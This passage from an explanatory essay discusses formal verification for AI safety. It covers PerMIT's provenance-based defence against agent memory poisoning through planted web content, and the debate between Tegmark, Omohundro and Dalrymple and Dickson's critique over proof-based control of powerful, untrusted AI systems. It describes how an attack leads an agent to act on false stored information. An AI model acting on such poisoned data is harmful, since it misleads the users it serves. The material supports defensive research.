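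Developers can still prove a substitute property that they can define, such as the missed-payments rule.

Attackers can plant false information in a web page, which an AI agent may store and act on weeks later. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful information", so a system that protects agents' memory needs a well-chosen substitute. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines trust by where information came from. Its system trusts a value only if the user typed it or confirmed it on screen. With this definition, the researchers proved, and checked in Lean, that every value reaching a sensitive tool, such as one that sends email, is something the user either typed or approved for that tool.

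The theorem assumes the screen shows each value faithfully. It can't protect a user who approves a fraudster's address, because Jiang and colleagues define trust as authorisation, not factual correctness. Approval also carries over to later tasks, so the agent can use an address approved for one email in another without asking again. The Lean proofs cover the core system for a single user, but not the extension that lets many users share memories.

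This is an improvement, since an attacker now has to get past a decision that someone can inspect afterwards. But the user, or an AI model acting for the user, still has to judge whether the information is harmful at the moment of approval.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees from programs to the effects of AI on the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that this is the only way to keep control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their plan extends the pairing of an untrusted solver with a small checker. A powerful, untrusted AI system would search for a safe program and a proof of its safety, and the checker would verify the proof.

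Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a guarantee would require. Someone has to supply a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. With $W$ for the world model, $\Phi$ for the safety specification and $\varepsilon$ for the accepted risk, a probabilistic guarantee has the form

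$$\Pr_W(\text{the system violates } \Phi) \le \varepsilon.$$

The lender might want a guarantee that at most 5% of approved applicants will default within two years. To prove this, it would need a world model of how people's finances change, which might assume that unemployment stays below 8%. If unemployment rises to 12%, the proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the lender's customers.

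Dickson (2024) criticizes this dependence on a model in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that a strong guarantee about the physical world would need both an accurate model and accurate measurements of the world's current state. For the dangers that worry people most, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, he thinks nobody will have such a model and measurements soon. People would also have to keep inspecting the physical system, because a proof about a machine doesn't show that the actual machine still matches its description.

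Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on guarantees of this kind. A bridge designer assumes a maximum wind speed and adds a margin, rather than predicting each gust. The proof about the car in a crosswind likewise needs only a limit on how fast the wind changes. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantees are relative to the world model, and allow for different degrees of rigour in each part.

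That reply works where people can agree on a cautious limit and measure whether conditions stay within it. The car's monitor can use readings from a wind gauge to hand over control before the proof stops applying. The lender could also monitor unemployment and stop lending when the rate passes 8%, but the guarantee would no longer cover loans it had already made. For an AI system that talks to millions of people, it is hard even to name the quantities that need a limit.

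AI agents now find many program proofs quickly and cheaply, much as Tegmark and Omohundro expected, and this has strengthened one part of the proponents' case since 2024. It doesn't answer Dickson's main objection, because cheaper proofs don't make the world model more accurate. De Moura, who is optimistic about proof, recognises that specifications for medical devices or voting systems involve values, and asks who decides what "correct" means. He argues that a formal, public specification at least lets people inspect those choices.

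Tegmark's own foundation is now working on a problem where the objection is much weaker, because cryptographers can define mathematically what an eavesdropper must not learn from an encrypted message. According to Lean's presentation, the foundation has joined Lean's developers and the makers of the encrypted messaging app Signal to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code.
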